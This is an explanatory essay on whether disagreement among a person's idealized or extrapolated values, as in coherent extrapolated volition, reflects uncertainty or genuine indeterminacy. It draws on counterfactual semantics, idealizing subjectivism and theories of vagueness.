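# When a person's extrapolated values disagree: uncertainty or indeterminacy

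## What does it mean for a person's extrapolated values to be spread?

A person's extrapolated values are the values they would have after some improvement in their thinking, such as learning more facts or reflecting for longer. Some proposals in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, would have an AI act on these values, because an AI that followed people's present wishes to the letter would carry out their mistakes too. But different reasonable ways of improving the same person's thinking may lead to different values. One of the results might be right without anyone knowing which, or there might be no single right result. In the second case, an AI would waste time by continuing to look for one, and may need some other way to choose.

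The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which would direct a very powerful AI by what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) builds up to the idea from a simple example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but a friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request without helping him, and Yudkowsky gives several explanations of why. Fred would be disappointed when he opened the box. He would predictably regret choosing A and would not regret choosing B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and named A only because he guessed wrong. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred actually picks his decision, and the sense in which he nonetheless wants box B his volition.

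The real Fred and the informed Fred differ by a single fact, and every informed Fred picks B. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and he is asked what code a benevolent AI should run. He would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expects that Freds living through different branches of history would probably write different AIs.

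Extrapolating a person's volition requires someone to specify a procedure. Yudkowsky's formula asks what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, names three main directions in which to extrapolate an individual. The first is more knowledge. A friend who asks for orange juice would want lemonade if he knew it was the only drink in the refrigerator. The second is exposure to more arguments. A long talk about what revenge does to civilizations might dissuade someone bent on it. The third is more self-knowledge. A campaigner who believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart might stop if he saw how much bitterness drives him. The list leaves much unspecified, including which part of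 a divided self should control the others.

An extrapolation is the set of values a person would have after one idealizing procedure. It is admissible if no accepted standard for idealizing rules it out as a fair account of that person's values. Brainwashing clearly fails this test, as does a procedure Yudkowsky imagines that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes its waving leaves. But several procedures may pass and still lead to different values, whether because the order of the arguments matters or because the person has conflicting ideals. Spread is disagreement among one person's admissible extrapolations. Disagreement between people is a separate problem that coherent extrapolated volition also has to handle, and it would remain even if each person's extrapolations all agreed.

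Yudkowsky, who introduced the word, used it more broadly to cover cases where a person's extrapolated volition "becomes unpredictable, intractable, or random". In his example, there is no spread if it is predictable whether someone will want a banana tomorrow, but there is spread if the best possible prediction is a 30% chance that they will. That chance may depend on variables that are quantum-random, determined but unknown, or too hard to compute.

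These sources of spread have little in common except that each can be expressed as a percentage. Where the outcome is determined but unknown, an answer already exists and better observation could find it. Where the computation is too hard, an answer also exists, and we may lack only the computing power to derive it from facts we already have. A quantum-random outcome is different because, on the usual understanding, nothing in the present state of the world fixes it. Tomorrow's events will still settle whether the person wants the banana, but if nobody carries out an idealization, no later event settles a random outcome within it. The definition also omits the case where every outcome is known but it remains open which of them counts as what the person wants. Yudkowsky called his quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them. His advice to leave options open, given humanity's own unpredictable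 course, does not depend on where the spread comes from.

The same essay defines two related terms. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if they got one but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Distance is how difficult it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self. A volition can be very distant but have no spread if every admissible procedure leads to the same conclusion and the present self finds it incomprehensible.

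### One result and two readings of it

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, describes a case that rules out ordinary ignorance. A person, H, has never seriously thought about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. An AI runs a hundred reasonable simulations in which H meets the subject for the first time. The presentation varies slightly between runs, and the AI asks for H's opinion at the end of each. In 45 runs, H endorses total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. In 15, H endorses average utilitarianism, which ranks them by wellbeing per person. In the other 40, H settles on a compromise.

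The difference would matter greatly to an AI with influence over the long-term future. Suppose one future holds ten billion people with a wellbeing of 6 each, and another holds two billion with a wellbeing of 9. The first has the greater total wellbeing, 60 billion against 18 billion, and the second has the higher average. An AI acting for H would have to know which to favour, but the hundred runs are split between them.

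On the uncertainty reading, one admissible extrapolation is the true one, but nobody knows which. If H's true values are those of a total utilitarian, then 55 of the hundred simulated people reached the wrong view, even though no one can identify the step where they went wrong. On the indeterminacy reading, nothing makes any one of the admissible extrapolations the true one, neither H's brain nor the standards for good idealizing. The 45 runs that ended in total utilitarianism are then no more correct than the 15 that ended in average utilitarianism. There are more of them, but varying the presentation differently might have changed the count.

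Both readings allow definite claims about H. All three theories rank a future in which ten billion people flourish above one in which the same ten billion suffer, so the spread does not affect that comparison. We can also face ignorance and indeterminacy at once, for instance if we don't know which runs were fair enough to count.

Armstrong says no uncertainty remains in this case, because the hundred runs exhaust what there is to know about H's potential opinions. He says one could round the result off to total utilitarianism, the most frequent answer, or rescale the three theories so that they are comparable and add them with weights of 45, 15 and 40. One could also give all three equal weight, or use a smoothed minimum, under which an outcome scores badly if any of the theories rates it badly. He considers all of these valid, since nobody has defined a way to resolve such a case.

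Armstrong calls what the blended options have in common fuzziness. He distinguishes it from uncertainty, which is ignorance about something in the world that further knowledge can resolve. Fuzziness concerns how an AI treats an ambiguity between categories that matter to someone's preferences, and it remains however much the AI learns. The two are easy to confuse because an AI that gives weight to all three theories can act much like one that is unsure which of them H holds. When more information arrives, however, the unsure AI should shift its weights towards the theory that the evidence favours, while the fuzzy AI has nothing left to learn that would change its weights. Armstrong puts fuzziness in a wider class of extrapolation choices, which someone must make whenever the examples do not determine how to extrapolate from them. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022),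 a podcast interview, illustrates the general problem using the concept of mass, which a person has to extend sensibly after learning that the world obeys special relativity.

The argument depends heavily on the stipulation that nothing remains to be known. A defender of the uncertainty reading can accept that the AI knows every opinion H might form and still hold that one of them has a better claim to be H's own, perhaps because it best fits the rest of H's character. On that view, knowing all the candidates is not enough to know which one is H's. And if H's real view were a fact that no one could ever discover, the spread would behave like fuzziness in practice, but the uncertainty reading would still be correct. A designer can also build in fuzziness without accepting the indeterminacy reading. Armstrong notes that one might do so purely for safety, because an AI that pursues a slightly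 wrong goal with great force can do great damage.

Readers of Armstrong's post asked whether fuzziness was just another name for moral uncertainty. One of them compared it instead to fuzzy sets, in which a thing can belong to a category to some degree. One example in that comment, a bioengineered cross between a cat and a dog, fits this idea because the animal really would sit on the border between categories. Another, a blurred photograph for which 70% of the plausible originals are cats, illustrates uncertainty instead, because the photograph was of something definite and a better camera would have shown what it was.

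J. Robert G. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes the same two situations with an example about a promise, the first half of which he takes from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson. You may have promised at a party to vote for Mary as party president, and you have since learned that another candidate has much better policies. In one version, you cannot remember whether you promised. In the other, you remember exactly what you said, but the words were ambiguous and you were drunk enough to make it a borderline case of promising. A recording of the evening would settle whether you promised in the first version, but not in the second, because you already know what you said. On the uncertainty reading, H's hundred runs are like the forgotten promise, and on the indeterminacy reading, they are like the borderline one.

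Whether spread reflects uncertainty or indeterminacy affects what work remains for the builders of an AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of deciding what the target of alignment should be from the epistemic problem of determining what people want. Under the uncertainty reading, spread is an epistemic problem and calls for better evidence about H. Under the indeterminacy reading, part of the problem is normative, because even after all the evidence is in, someone still has to decide how an AI should treat values that do not yield a unique answer. Some recent proposals do not rely on a unique answer. For example, *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI should support human flourishing, but does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

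### Utilities, expected value and a decision table

Comparing ways of choosing under the two readings requires numbers for how good each option is. A utility function supplies them by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person prefers. When an act could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by how probable each outcome is given the act:

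$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Expected value is the same weighted average for any numerical measure of how good an option is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it guarantees a dry but encumbered walk, worth 5. Leaving it at home gives a wet walk worth 0 if it rains and a dry, unencumbered one worth 10 if it does not. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the encumbered walk were instead worth 4, the wet walk 2 and the dry, unencumbered walk 8, the order of preference would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the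 sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities as well as on their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act has the higher expected utility.

A small example can show most of the disagreements about how to act on spread values. Suppose a person has just two admissible extrapolations, and an AI acting for that person has four options.

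| Option | Value on extrapolation 1 | Value on extrapolation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 |
| M (middle option) | 70 | 70 |
| S (default) | 50 | 50 |

Option A is ideal according to extrapolation 1 and worthless according to extrapolation 2, and B is the reverse. The default, S, is what happens if the AI leaves things as they are. Both extrapolations rank M above S, but neither ranks it first. Under the uncertainty reading, one of the two columns gives the person's true values and the other is a mistake. Under the indeterminacy reading, neither column gives the true values.

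The table assumes a common scale, on which 100 in one column is worth as much as 100 in the other. Utility theory does not provide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Alice's 10 need not equal Bob's 10, and the same problem arises for two extrapolations of one person. If we multiply every number in the second column by ten, extrapolation 2 still ranks the options, and gambles among them, as before. But the average of the two columns, which favoured M with 70 over B with 50, now favours B with 500 over M with 385.

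Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have argued for years about how to compare what is at stake under different moral theories. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* quotes William MacAskill's question, "For which theory is there more at stake?" In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Christian Tarsney reports that sceptics think it is impossible to hedge between theories as different as Kantianism and utilitarianism. He more modestly proposes looking for classes of theories that share enough principles to support a comparison.

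Such an approach looks promising for H's candidate theories, because total and average utilitarianism rank outcomes identically when the number of people is fixed. One could try to match their scales for a fixed population by making an extra unit of wellbeing for one person count equally on both. But the exchange rate would depend on the population size chosen as the standard, and neither theory specifies one. In a population of one billion, the extra unit raises the total by 1 and the average by a billionth, so the average must be multiplied by a billion, or by eight billion if the population is eight billion.

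## Is there a fact about what someone would want under ideal conditions?

The uncertainty reading is correct only if something makes one of a person's extrapolations the true one. Whether anything does depends partly on why the extrapolations differ.

There is still a true answer about what a person would want when we don't know enough about their brain or lack the computing power to work it out. Neither limit produces spread in the narrow sense, because there is one extrapolation and several guesses about it. The exception is a procedure that never ends. If a woman is supposed to reflect until her views settle, but she would alternate between two views forever, no amount of computing power could reveal her final view because she would never reach one.

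When the outcome of a reflection that never takes place would depend on chance, it is harder to tell whether the outcome is uncertain or indeterminate. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact even about how an untossed coin would have landed. A builder could avoid this dispute by asking for the probability of each outcome instead, since there can be a fact that someone has a 45% chance of reaching a certain view.

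A different problem is that the result may depend on the order in which someone learns things. Each order may have a definite result, but we lack a reason to count one order as the right one. Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *On the limits of idealized values*. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, so you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. You would have ended up with different convictions if you had met a different partner. Reflection under ideal conditions may depend on similar accidents, even if every version of you eventually reads the same books.

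Results can also vary because the builder left the procedure vague. "What she would want if she knew more and thought calmly" does not specify how much more, how calmly or for how long. The builder can add details until the AI computes only one result, but those details settle what the woman values only if something about her justifies them.

Finally, people have conflicts they have not settled. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that no morally relevant difference separates the two cases. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the last. His conflict already has an answer, provided that he would make the same choice however the question was presented. Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to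 suffer and wishes she didn't. If she has no stable way of resolving such conflicts, hers may have no answer until she resolves it.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* lists change over time as a third problem of specification, alongside the normative and epistemic ones, because social norms shift and AI systems may shift them. Change alone doesn't create a spread, since a person can have definite values in May and different definite values in June. But if an AI influences which values the person will have in June, the June self's guidance isn't neutral, and the problem resembles the one about the order of learning.

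The case of H, whose hundred simulated introductions to population ethics split 45-15-40, includes several of these sources. Armstrong assumes that we understand the brain and have enough computing power. The remaining sources are the variation in how H is introduced to the subject and whatever conflict in H makes such small variations matter.

### "She would have wanted X"

Proposals to follow a person's extrapolated values rely on counterfactuals such as "if she had reflected, she would have wanted X". On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, this counterfactual is true if she wants X in the closest possible worlds where she reflects. A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone, and the closest ones are those that otherwise most resemble the actual world. In *Unspecific antecedents*, Wolfgang Schwarz writes that people seem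 to apply this idea by rewinding history to shortly before the supposed event, changing it so that the event happens, and letting things run on under the laws of nature.

The simulations of H do roughly this, and they give different results. Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* illustrates the dispute with the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? A world where both are Italian seems as close to ours as a world where both are French. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), Lewis held that "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" are both false, because Bizet is French in some of the closest worlds and Italian in others.

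Stalnaker instead defended a principle called conditional excluded middle. If A > C means "if A had been the case, C would have been the case", the principle is

$$(A > C) \lor (A > \neg C)$$

So either Bizet would have been Italian or he would not. Stalnaker held that exactly one world counts as closest, but that our notion of similarity is too vague to determine which. One way of making the notion precise makes it true that Bizet would have been Italian, and another makes it true that he would not. Every way makes one of the two true, so the disjunction is true, but it is indeterminate which half is true.

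Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, also accepts conditional excluded middle, but explains it with brute counterfactual facts, which are facts about what would have happened that do not follow from any ordinary facts about what did happen. On this view, one of the two sentences about Bizet is true and the other is false, but we could not discover which by learning more ordinary facts.

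Assume that the hundred ways of introducing H to population ethics are all equally close to actuality. The three accounts then give these verdicts:

| Account | "H would have endorsed total utilitarianism" | "H would not have endorsed total utilitarianism" |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | False | False |
| Stalnaker | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Brute counterfactual facts | True or false, but unknown | The opposite, but unknown |

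On all three accounts, H would have endorsed total utilitarianism, average utilitarianism or a compromise. For Lewis, this is true even though H would not have endorsed any particular one of them. For Stalnaker, H would have endorsed a particular one, but it is indeterminate which. Neither account leaves a hidden answer for an AI to find, so only the third, on which there are brute facts about which one H would have endorsed, fits the uncertainty reading.

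The way people assign probabilities supports conditional excluded middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people think it is 50% likely that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and 50% likely that it would have landed tails. These probabilities add up to 100%, which is hard to explain if both claims can be false. People would presumably also say that H was 45% likely to have endorsed total utilitarianism, 15% likely to have endorsed average utilitarianism and 40% likely to have settled on a compromise. On Lewis's account all three claims are false, so anyone who knew the facts should give each a probability of zero. A follower of Lewis can reply that people who answer "45%" are reporting the chance of that outcome given that H reflects, and Lewis's account allows such chances.

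Ordinary language also seems to favour Stalnaker. "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" sounds equivalent to "every student would have failed if they had goofed off", as conditional excluded middle predicts. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, reply that many other words create the same impression where the corresponding principle is plainly false. For example, "Sam doesn't want to leave" normally suggests that Sam wants to stay, but Sam may not care either way. Similarly, a simulated H who does not want an AI to maximize total wellbeing need not want it to avoid doing so.

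Todd and colleagues also explain why brute counterfactual facts are hard to accept. Their example is a hundred identical fair coins that nobody ever flips and whose behaviour is truly random. If there is a fact about how each would have landed, then the first might have landed tails and the second heads, although nothing about the coins or the rest of the world accounts for the difference. Physics would be incomplete, since it doesn't cover such facts, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn them even in principle. Todd and colleagues argue that conditional excluded middle readily leads to such facts, because either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is true, and nothing else could make it true. Anyone defending Stalnaker has to fault this reasoning, for instance by denying that a true disjunction must have a true half. Timothy Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence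 and subjunctive conditionals*, prefers Lewis's side because it preserves bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

Stefánsson accepts the drawbacks so that ordinary claims about what would have happened can still be true. We think a plate would have fallen to the floor if someone had dropped it, but on a common interpretation of quantum mechanics there is a tiny chance that it would have flown off sideways. If any such chance makes the counterfactual false, most of our beliefs about what would have happened are false. He also accepts that there is a fact about how the plate would have been dropped. By the same reasoning, there would be a fact about which of the hundred introductions H would have had.

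Even if there is such a fact, it does little to support the uncertainty reading. Suppose it is a brute fact that H would have endorsed average utilitarianism. Nothing in H's character or reasoning explains why, because the same H endorsed total utilitarianism in 45 runs. We consult a person's idealized self because we expect the answer to reflect something about the person, but this answer would reflect only chance. An AI that learned this fact would therefore have hardly any more reason to favour average utilitarianism on H's behalf.

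H's case differs from the coins in two ways. If the simulations are deterministic, there is a fact about what H would conclude from each particular introduction, on any of the three accounts. H's conclusions vary across the simulations because "if H had met the subject" does not specify which introduction H gets. Stefánsson separates this problem, an underspecified first half of the conditional, from the problem of chance. More detail can remove an underspecification, but no amount of detail about how someone flips a truly random coin determines how it lands.

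The other difference is that an account of idealized values needs good conditions, while the standard account of counterfactuals uses the conditions closest to the actual ones. Schwarz considers the sentence "If I had gone for a run today, I would feel less tired", said by someone who usually runs in the morning or early afternoon. We take it to cover runs at those times but not a run at 3 a.m. If H usually thinks about philosophy late at night and half asleep, the realistic ways for H to reflect may be poor ways to find out what H values. Alan Hájek objects in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that considering only the most similar worlds also makes some implausibly specific counterfactuals true. If one of the hundred introductions were slightly more like H's actual life than the rest, its result would become what H would have wanted, and so slight a resemblance seems far too weak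 a reason for that.

### Which idealization counts?

So the semantics of counterfactuals doesn't settle which procedure to use, and Carlsmith argues that it may be impossible to settle. He is criticizing idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after idealization. The "because" requires these attitudes to explain the value. If idealized people valued friendship only because they had discovered that it was valuable anyway, idealization would be a way to find out what is valuable, but wouldn't explain why it is.

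He begins by comparing humans with Clippy, an imaginary robot that maximizes paperclips. Its programmers wrote this goal into a utility function slot, the part of it that holds its values. We can make Clippy more intelligent or better informed and check whether the slot's contents have changed. If humans had such a slot, we could read their values directly and would not need to idealize them. But human beliefs, desires, habits and intuitions are a tangled mess, and idealization is meant to turn them into something that can play the role of Clippy's slot. On this view, a person's values just are whatever the procedure produces, so we can't require it to leave their values unchanged.

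Subjectivists also believe we can't test the procedure against an independent truth. The best judge of the time is the person whose judgements match the actual time, but idealized values have nothing comparable to match. Some procedures are clearly bad, such as hitting someone on the head or rewiring their brain, which could make almost anyone want to eat bricks. Other cases are less clear. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns altruists into egoists. You might regard it as brainwashing before you read it, but afterwards you would think you had seen the truth about life. Something has to determine whether your idealization includes reading the novel, and Carlsmith considers three candidates: a standard independent of your attitudes, your current attitudes, and the attitudes you would have if idealized.

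The most promising independent standard is full information. It corrects mistakes about means, such as drinking petrol in the belief that it is gin. But Harriet can know every fact about her co-worker and her own psychology and still have to decide whether her sadistic desire or her wish to be rid of it should prevail. If Hume was right that knowing some of the facts cannot settle what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them cannot settle it either. Reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together, has the same problem. Someone has to decide how much weight to give to simple principles and how much to strong intuitions, and for a subjectivist there is no independent truth about which balance is right.

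Some theories hold that a person's good is whatever they would want if fully informed. Philosophers criticizing these theories had already questioned whether full information picks out a single point of view. J. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), pointed out that people have to take in facts through some medium, such as a description or a picture, and that different presentations of the same facts can produce different desires. The facts do not determine which presentation to use. H's hundred slightly different introductions to population ethics look like an instance of this problem.

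David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that full information accounts are unworkable. To compare the lives open to you, your informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. If it lived them one after another, the earlier lives would change how it experienced the later ones. After living in a dozen cities, for example, it couldn't experience a sheltered life as a sheltered person does. Wiping its memory between lives and restoring everything at the end would avoid this, but would leave it with many conflicting perspectives and no obvious way to combine them. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), added that a person's traits affect what they can appreciate, so there may be no single perspective from which someone could appreciate every life. A person who changed enough to appreciate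 them all might no longer have any special authority over what is good for the original person.

Carlsmith illustrates the worry about authority by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and cannot explain why in terms the present Carlsmith could follow. A dog could also be enhanced into such a being, but few people would let the enhanced dog's wishes decide whether to put down the original. Peter Railton's version of the theory eases the problem a little. On his view, what matters is what your informed self would want you to want in your actual situation, so you need not share its exotic tastes. But if there are several equally well-informed selves, they may give you different advice.

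If facts alone don't determine which procedure to use, the person's present attitudes might. Yudkowsky takes this approach when he writes of being "more the people we wished we were". But people can be just as torn about how to reflect as about what to value. Telling a divided person to use their favourite procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to settle the matter by a vote, using the best method. Carlsmith also asks why wishes about one's own desires should outrank the desires themselves. And if present attitudes settle the question, a person can never be mistaken about how to idealize, even if they endorse a procedure that locks in their current prejudices and shuts out further information.

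The remaining option is to use the procedure the person would choose if idealized, but we can't identify that procedure without already knowing how to idealize them. Requiring a procedure to lead to its own endorsement isn't enough, because someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing for making them care about paperclips. Adding further checks leads to a regress. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step, and asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more levels of checking.

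Subjectivists therefore have no obvious way to single out one procedure. This alone does not show that anyone's values are indeterminate, because different procedures might still lead to the same values.

### What follows if the answers differ, and why they might not

Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) defends a theory related to idealizing subjectivism, on which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to mean imagining it as fully as possible. He also has to specify who "we" are, and the theory runs into trouble if our dispositions differ. Andy Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) calls this failure to converge a recurring problem for such theories. A theorist can respond to differences between people by talking only about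 what is valuable for each person. Applied to differences between extrapolations of one person, the same response yields only what is valuable for each extrapolation, so an AI acting for that person still has no single answer.

Lukas Gloor accepts this result in his essays on moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes. He calls a person's values under-defined if equally defensible ways of reflecting would lead them to different conclusions. In *Population Ethics Without Axiology* (2022), he argues that population ethics is especially prone to this. Concern for other people's interests gives a good deal of guidance when it is already settled who will exist, but much less when our choice determines who will exist and what interests they will have. If Gloor is right, this would explain why H's runs split over population ethics but agree that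 a given group of people should flourish and not suffer.

The opposing view is that each person is already running a definite procedure for working out their values, even if they could not describe it. Their uncertainty about their values is then uncertainty about the output of an unfinished computation. Carlsmith agrees that there is something a given person would do in each fully specified situation, but he doubts that all these responses carry out one plan, rather than including noise and mistakes. Suppose Bob would settle moral questions by imagining a parliament whose delegates represent different moral views. The parliament he sets up might depend on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he has read certain books. If we ask Bob which of these situations best represents his plan, his answer may also depend on such factors.

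This reply is a strong objection to the claim that everyone has such a plan, but some people may have one for some questions. Giovanni, who would reliably give up the same belief, comes close to having one. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests a more modest approach, in which a person improves in small steps and each improved self approves the next step. Early steps, such as getting enough sleep and time to think, may be easy to agree on. But the commenter grants that even these can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires, so two careful sequences of small steps could still lead to very different values.

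The results might also converge. H's hundred runs record first impressions, and perhaps all hundred simulated people would agree if they kept thinking for long enough. The 45-15-40 split would then be temporary, and the uncertainty reading would be right to treat it as ignorance of where H's reflection leads. Carlsmith allows that this could happen, and that the choice of procedure may not matter if a wide range of procedures, taken to their limits, reach the same place. But he gives no evidence that they do. He also notes that some idea might take over every version of a person on the way to full information and still be, in some sense, wrong, so agreement would not show that the procedures were good.

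Partial convergence is easier to believe in. Few of anyone's plausible idealized selves would want to maximize helium or torture cats, so doing either would be a mistake for nearly all of us, even if those selves disagree about much else. Carlsmith compares this to baldness, since some people are definitely bald even though no exact number of hairs marks the boundary.

A moral realist, who believes that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes to them, would reject the assumption that procedures have nothing to track. For a realist, a good procedure is one that tends to lead people to the true theory of population ethics. Carlsmith, replying to a comment on the essay, distinguishes two forms of this view. On internalist realism, idealized attitudes always converge on the truth, so any remaining disagreement shows that someone's attitudes are not yet fully idealized. On externalist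 realism, even a perfectly idealized person may miss the truth. H's idealized selves might then remain divided over population ethics even though it has a right answer, and an AI that followed that answer might do something H would never want. Moral realism is also unlikely to settle questions about other values, such as whether someone torn between a quiet life by the sea and a busy one in the city would, on reflection, want the sea.

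Carlsmith once thought that one could put off choosing between these views, because one should carry out one's idealization procedure whichever is true. He reasoned that if either form of realism is true, idealizing is still our best route to the truth, and if subjectivism is true, idealizing determines what is valuable. He has since become more doubtful, because this advice assumes that a person has one well-defined idealization procedure.

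## What does it mean to say that someone's values are indeterminate?

If there is no single well-defined way to idealize a person's values, the facts may not settle whether some claims about those values are true. Philosophers have mostly studied such claims through vague words. For example, the colour of a Kidd's Orange Red apple lies between orange and red. Schoenfield notes in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016) that you could examine one and measure the light it reflects, and still have no answer to whether it is red.

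The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the term "absolute borderline case" for something that no possible inquiry could settle. In a relative borderline case, only a particular method fails. For example, you may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but weighing and measuring him may give the answer. A person whose extrapolations differ is a relative borderline case on the uncertainty reading and an absolute one on the indeterminacy reading.

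### From colour patches to values

Supervaluationism is a theory of absolute borderline cases. Suppose ten coloured patches run from clear red at patch 1 to clear orange at patch 10. We begin with every way of sorting them into red and not red. We then discard any that gets a clear case wrong, such as one that counts patch 1 as not red. We also discard any that counts a patch as red but not a redder one, such as patch 6 but not patch 5. Suppose four ways remain, which put the last red patch at 4, 5, 6 or 7. If nothing about the patches or our use of "red" favours one of the four, each is called a sharpening.

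A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening and determinately false if it is false on every sharpening. If it is true on some and false on others, it is indeterminate. So patch 3 is determinately red, patch 9 is determinately not red, and it is indeterminate whether patch 6 is red.

Some claims are closer to being determinately true than others. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, measures this by the share of sharpenings on which a claim is true. If S is the set of sharpenings, then

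$$\text{degree of truth of } p = \frac{|\{s \in S : p \text{ is true on } s\}|}{|S|}$$

"Patch 6 is red" is true on two of the four sharpenings, so its degree of truth is 0.5. "Patch 6 is red or it is not red" has degree 1, and "patch 6 is red and it is not red" has degree 0. Fuzzy logic also uses degrees of truth, but it usually assigns "P and Q" the lower of the two parts' values, so this contradiction would have degree 0.5.

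Counting works only if there are finitely many sharpenings. If there are infinitely many, we need a measure, a rule that assigns each set of sharpenings a size between 0 and 1. In *Degree supervaluational logic*, Williams (2010) takes no position on whether any one measure captures the relative number of sharpenings in an infinite set. A measure could reflect something other than number, such as how well the sharpenings fit the facts that give our words their meanings.

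We apply the theory to a person's values by treating each admissible extrapolation as a sharpening. If all hundred of H's runs are admissible and the 40 compromises are the same view, the 45-15-40 split gives these results.

| Claim | Degree of truth | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H's values favour total utilitarianism | 0.45 | Indeterminate |
| H's values favour average utilitarianism | 0.15 | Indeterminate |
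| H's values favour the compromise | 0.40 | Indeterminate |
| H's values favour one of these three views | 1 | Determinately true |
| H's values favour both total and average utilitarianism | 0 | Determinately false |
| H's values rank ten billion people flourishing above the same people suffering | 1 | Determinately true |

The fourth row is determinately true because every run ended in one of the three views, though not always the same one. If D means "it is determinate that", and T, A and C stand for the first three claims, then D(T or A or C) is true, but DT, DA and DC are all false. Stalnaker's treatment of Bizet and Verdi has the same structure.

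The theory also applies to particular choices. In the earlier choice between ten billion people and two billion happier ones, total utilitarianism favours the larger population and average utilitarianism the smaller. The statement "H's values favour the larger population" has a degree of truth of 0.85 if the compromise also favours the larger population and 0.45 if it doesn't, so it is indeterminate either way.

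These figures depend on what we count as a sharpening. If we treat the three theories, rather than the hundred runs, as the sharpenings, each of the first three claims is true to degree one third, but the statuses in the last column stay the same. An argument that uses only those statuses therefore has a firmer basis than one that needs the number 0.45.

### The same table, read as ignorance

Epistemicists believe that one way of sorting the patches is correct, so there is a last red patch. They think patch 6 is a borderline case because we cannot know whether it is red. Timothy Williamson gave the best-known defence of this view in his book *Vagueness* (1994).

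Williamson attributes our ignorance to how words get their meanings. Suppose that "bald" applies to people with fewer than 3,832 hairs, and that someone guesses this number. If people had used the word very slightly differently, as they easily might have, the boundary would have been 3,831 and the same guess would have been false. A belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge, even if it is true.

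An epistemicist could accept the claims in H's table but would interpret the numbers differently. On this view, one of the first three claims is true and the other two are false, and 0.45 might be the probability that the first is true. The spread then reflects ignorance, as on the uncertainty reading, but the unknown fact need not be a hidden conviction of H's. If Williamson is right about meaning, it may depend on how English speakers use phrases like "what H values", in which case an AI that discovered it would have learned more about English than about H.

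Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, objects that epistemicism blurs the difference between facts we cannot discover and questions with no factual answer. Physicists have needed this distinction. For example, Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no one could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. Our theories may also imply that we can never learn certain details about the inside of a black hole, but few people would conclude that those details do not exist. Field finds it incredible that there is a hidden fact of that sort about whether a moderately wealthy man is rich.

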